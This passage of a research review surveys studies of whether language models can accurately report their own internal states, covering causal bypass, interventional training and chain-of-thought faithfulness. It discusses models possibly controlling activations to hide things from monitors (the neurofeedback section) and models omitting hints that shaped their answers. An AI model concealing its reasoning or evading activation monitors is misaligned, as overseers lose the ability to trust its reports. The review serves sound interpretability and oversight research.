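Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked about internal mechanisms more directly. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". A model then had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another task, it had to predict how removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. They trained both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B to make these predictions about Qwen:

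| Model making the prediction | Exactly right about replaced activity | Exactly right about removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the trained models as privileged access. A third task points to a somewhat different explanation. The models had to describe what kinds of text activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B, and its close relatives did this as well as it did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B 77.0, the version trained to follow instructions 77.1, and Qwen 70.3.

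All of these models also received the feature as an input, so none had information the others lacked. Llama and its relatives were better at interpreting it, presumably because they represent things in similar ways. Li and colleagues found that the more alike two models' activations were, the better one could explain the other. This ability is useful for building tools that explain models, but it is not quite self-knowledge.

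Results from other comparisons conflict. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama 3.1 8B model to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model judged them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did. That comparison left out closely related models, so similarity could again explain part of the advantage.

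Training a model to explain its behaviour may also change that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models trained on a fixed set of explanations of their original behaviour. As their behaviour shifted, the models' own explanations came to fit the new behaviour better than the training explanations did. Developers might therefore not need to keep updating the explanations during training, though the experiments covered only one narrow kind of task.

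### Reports that bypass the state

A language model's report of an internal state may rely on something that usually accompanies the state and not on the state itself. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this problem *causal bypass*. An office worker could similarly give a fairly accurate report of the temperature outside by looking at the date, but he would miss a sudden frost in July.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested whether a model's reports depend on the internal values they describe. They trained models to report very simple quantities, such as the activation of one neuron while the model reads a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the natural values. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random number during the calculation. For neurons in late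 layers, and for words well before the question, the reports usually tracked the new number no better than chance. The reports did track the new number for some neurons in early layers, with correlations as high as 0.86.

The remedy, *interventional training*, makes such replacements during training and rewards the model for reporting the new value. This removed most of the bypass. It also made reports of unaltered values more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text for a model trained on English. The ability carried over to other positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

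Tang and colleagues also switched off the trained changes while the model read the text, so that the neuron behaved exactly as in the original model. With ordinary training, the reports then failed to follow replaced values even in early layers. The model apparently had to change how it processed the text before it could report on the neuron, so a trained report may accurately describe the trained model but not the original.

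These results make high scores from other kinds of training harder to interpret. Plunkett and colleagues changed the models' preferences through training, which could have changed the reports independently of the preferences. A stricter test would be to alter a preference directly in the model's activations during a decision and check whether the report changed to match.

### Changing a state without changing the words

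If a model can monitor its internal states, it may also be able to control them, perhaps to hide something from researchers who inspect them. Lindsey told models either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while writing an unrelated sentence. The models represented aquariums more strongly than normal in both cases, but most strongly when told to think about them.

In that experiment the prompt named the target. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tests whether models can find and change a state that the prompt doesn't name, much as people in a brain scanner learn to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which brain activity controls it. The model must write the same sentence on each of 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score from 0 to 100 from a probe that reads its activations for a property such as positive sentiment. The model has to raise the score but isn't told what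 it measures.

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models. In the sentiment experiment, middle-layer activations became more positive over the session whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Rewards had statistically significant effects in some experiments, but these effects were small and varied across models and sentence types.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone who monitors activations, but the task is very hard. Fifty single numbers give a model little information about which of its thousands of activations matter, so it may have failed to learn the rule even if it had some access to its own states. Lindsey's result suggests that the task would be easier for a model that had information about what a monitor detects.

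### When the explanation is wrong

Models also give confident explanations that don't match what they did. For example, in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It probably learned to explain addition from written explanations and separately developed an internal method that worked.

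That single case study doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves. Researchers have measured rates for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a note saying which option is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

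Newer models may write about a hint in their reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that open-weight reasoning models did this at rates from 38.7% to 72.2%, depending on the type of hint. DeepSeek-V3.2 left the hint out of its answer in 80 of the 82 cases where the hint had encouraged it to agree with somebody. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference.

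These are failures to disclose an internal state rather than to detect it, since the hint was in the prompt and the model had already written about it. A user who sees only the answer gets a misleading account with either kind of failure.

Written reasoning seems to be more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, along with work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An easy question with a hint is a hard test of honesty because the model can answer it without writing out any reasoning. The low rates of disclosure on such questions may not apply to long problems whose steps the model has to write down.

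It is hard to tell whether the newest models are better overall. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

### What the formal limits add

None of these errors follows from a theorem about self-reference, but there are two limits on what such reports can contain. One is that a short report can't distinguish all of a large model's possible internal states, because the model's activations for a single token may take up about ten million bits, while a report of fifty tokens can carry only about 850.

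People rarely need that much detail. Reporting whether somebody injected a concept takes one bit of information, and identifying which of 50 concepts it was takes fewer than six, so a short answer can easily convey either.

The other limit applies to a model's reports about the answer it is currently giving. Suppose the software outputs "yes" or "no", whichever scores higher in the model's last layer, and a user asks, "Is your score for 'no' higher than your score for 'yes' right now?" Either answer would be false, as with Wolpert's question "is your answer no?", so better introspection would not help.

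The user could ask the model to reply "A" or "B" instead, or ask about its scores for an earlier word. Either change would remove the contradiction, because the answer would no longer determine the state it describes.

### Checking a report from outside

Researchers can compare a model's report with its activations. To check the claim that a customer's name did not influence a loan decision, they could train a probe to detect the customer's likely ethnicity from the model's activations. But a positive result would not show that the claim was false, because a model may represent information that it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

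A better check is to change the information and see whether the decision changes, as Li and colleagues did with hints. This can reveal when a model falsely denies that the information influenced its decision, but it doesn't show that a correct answer came from introspection. To test that, researchers would also have to change the model's internal state and see whether its report changes too.

Altering activations can also mislead researchers, since it may put the model in a state it would never reach naturally. Strong injections made Claude incoherent, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how injection results apply to more natural conditions. Tang and colleagues therefore require a model's reports to match both natural and altered values. A model that passes only with natural values is producing its reports without using the state, while one that passes only with altered values has probably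 just learned to spot anomalies.

The measurements used to judge models' reports also contain errors, so when a report and a measurement disagree, the measurement may be wrong. The probes in the neurofeedback experiments classified new examples correctly 73.1% of the time on average. Li and colleagues found that their trained model's descriptions of features predicted when those features would be active slightly better than the reference descriptions did (45.1 versus 43.3).

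Researchers have checked written reasoning by comparing the text with features and circuits inside the model, and by removing the knowledge behind a particular step to see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that standards of faithfulness in this work are still specific to particular tasks. A model that reports accurately on injected words may still misreport why it refused a loan, so each kind of report needs its own check. Developers would also need to keep some of those checks out of training, because if they train a model until its reports agree with a probe, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the reports are true.
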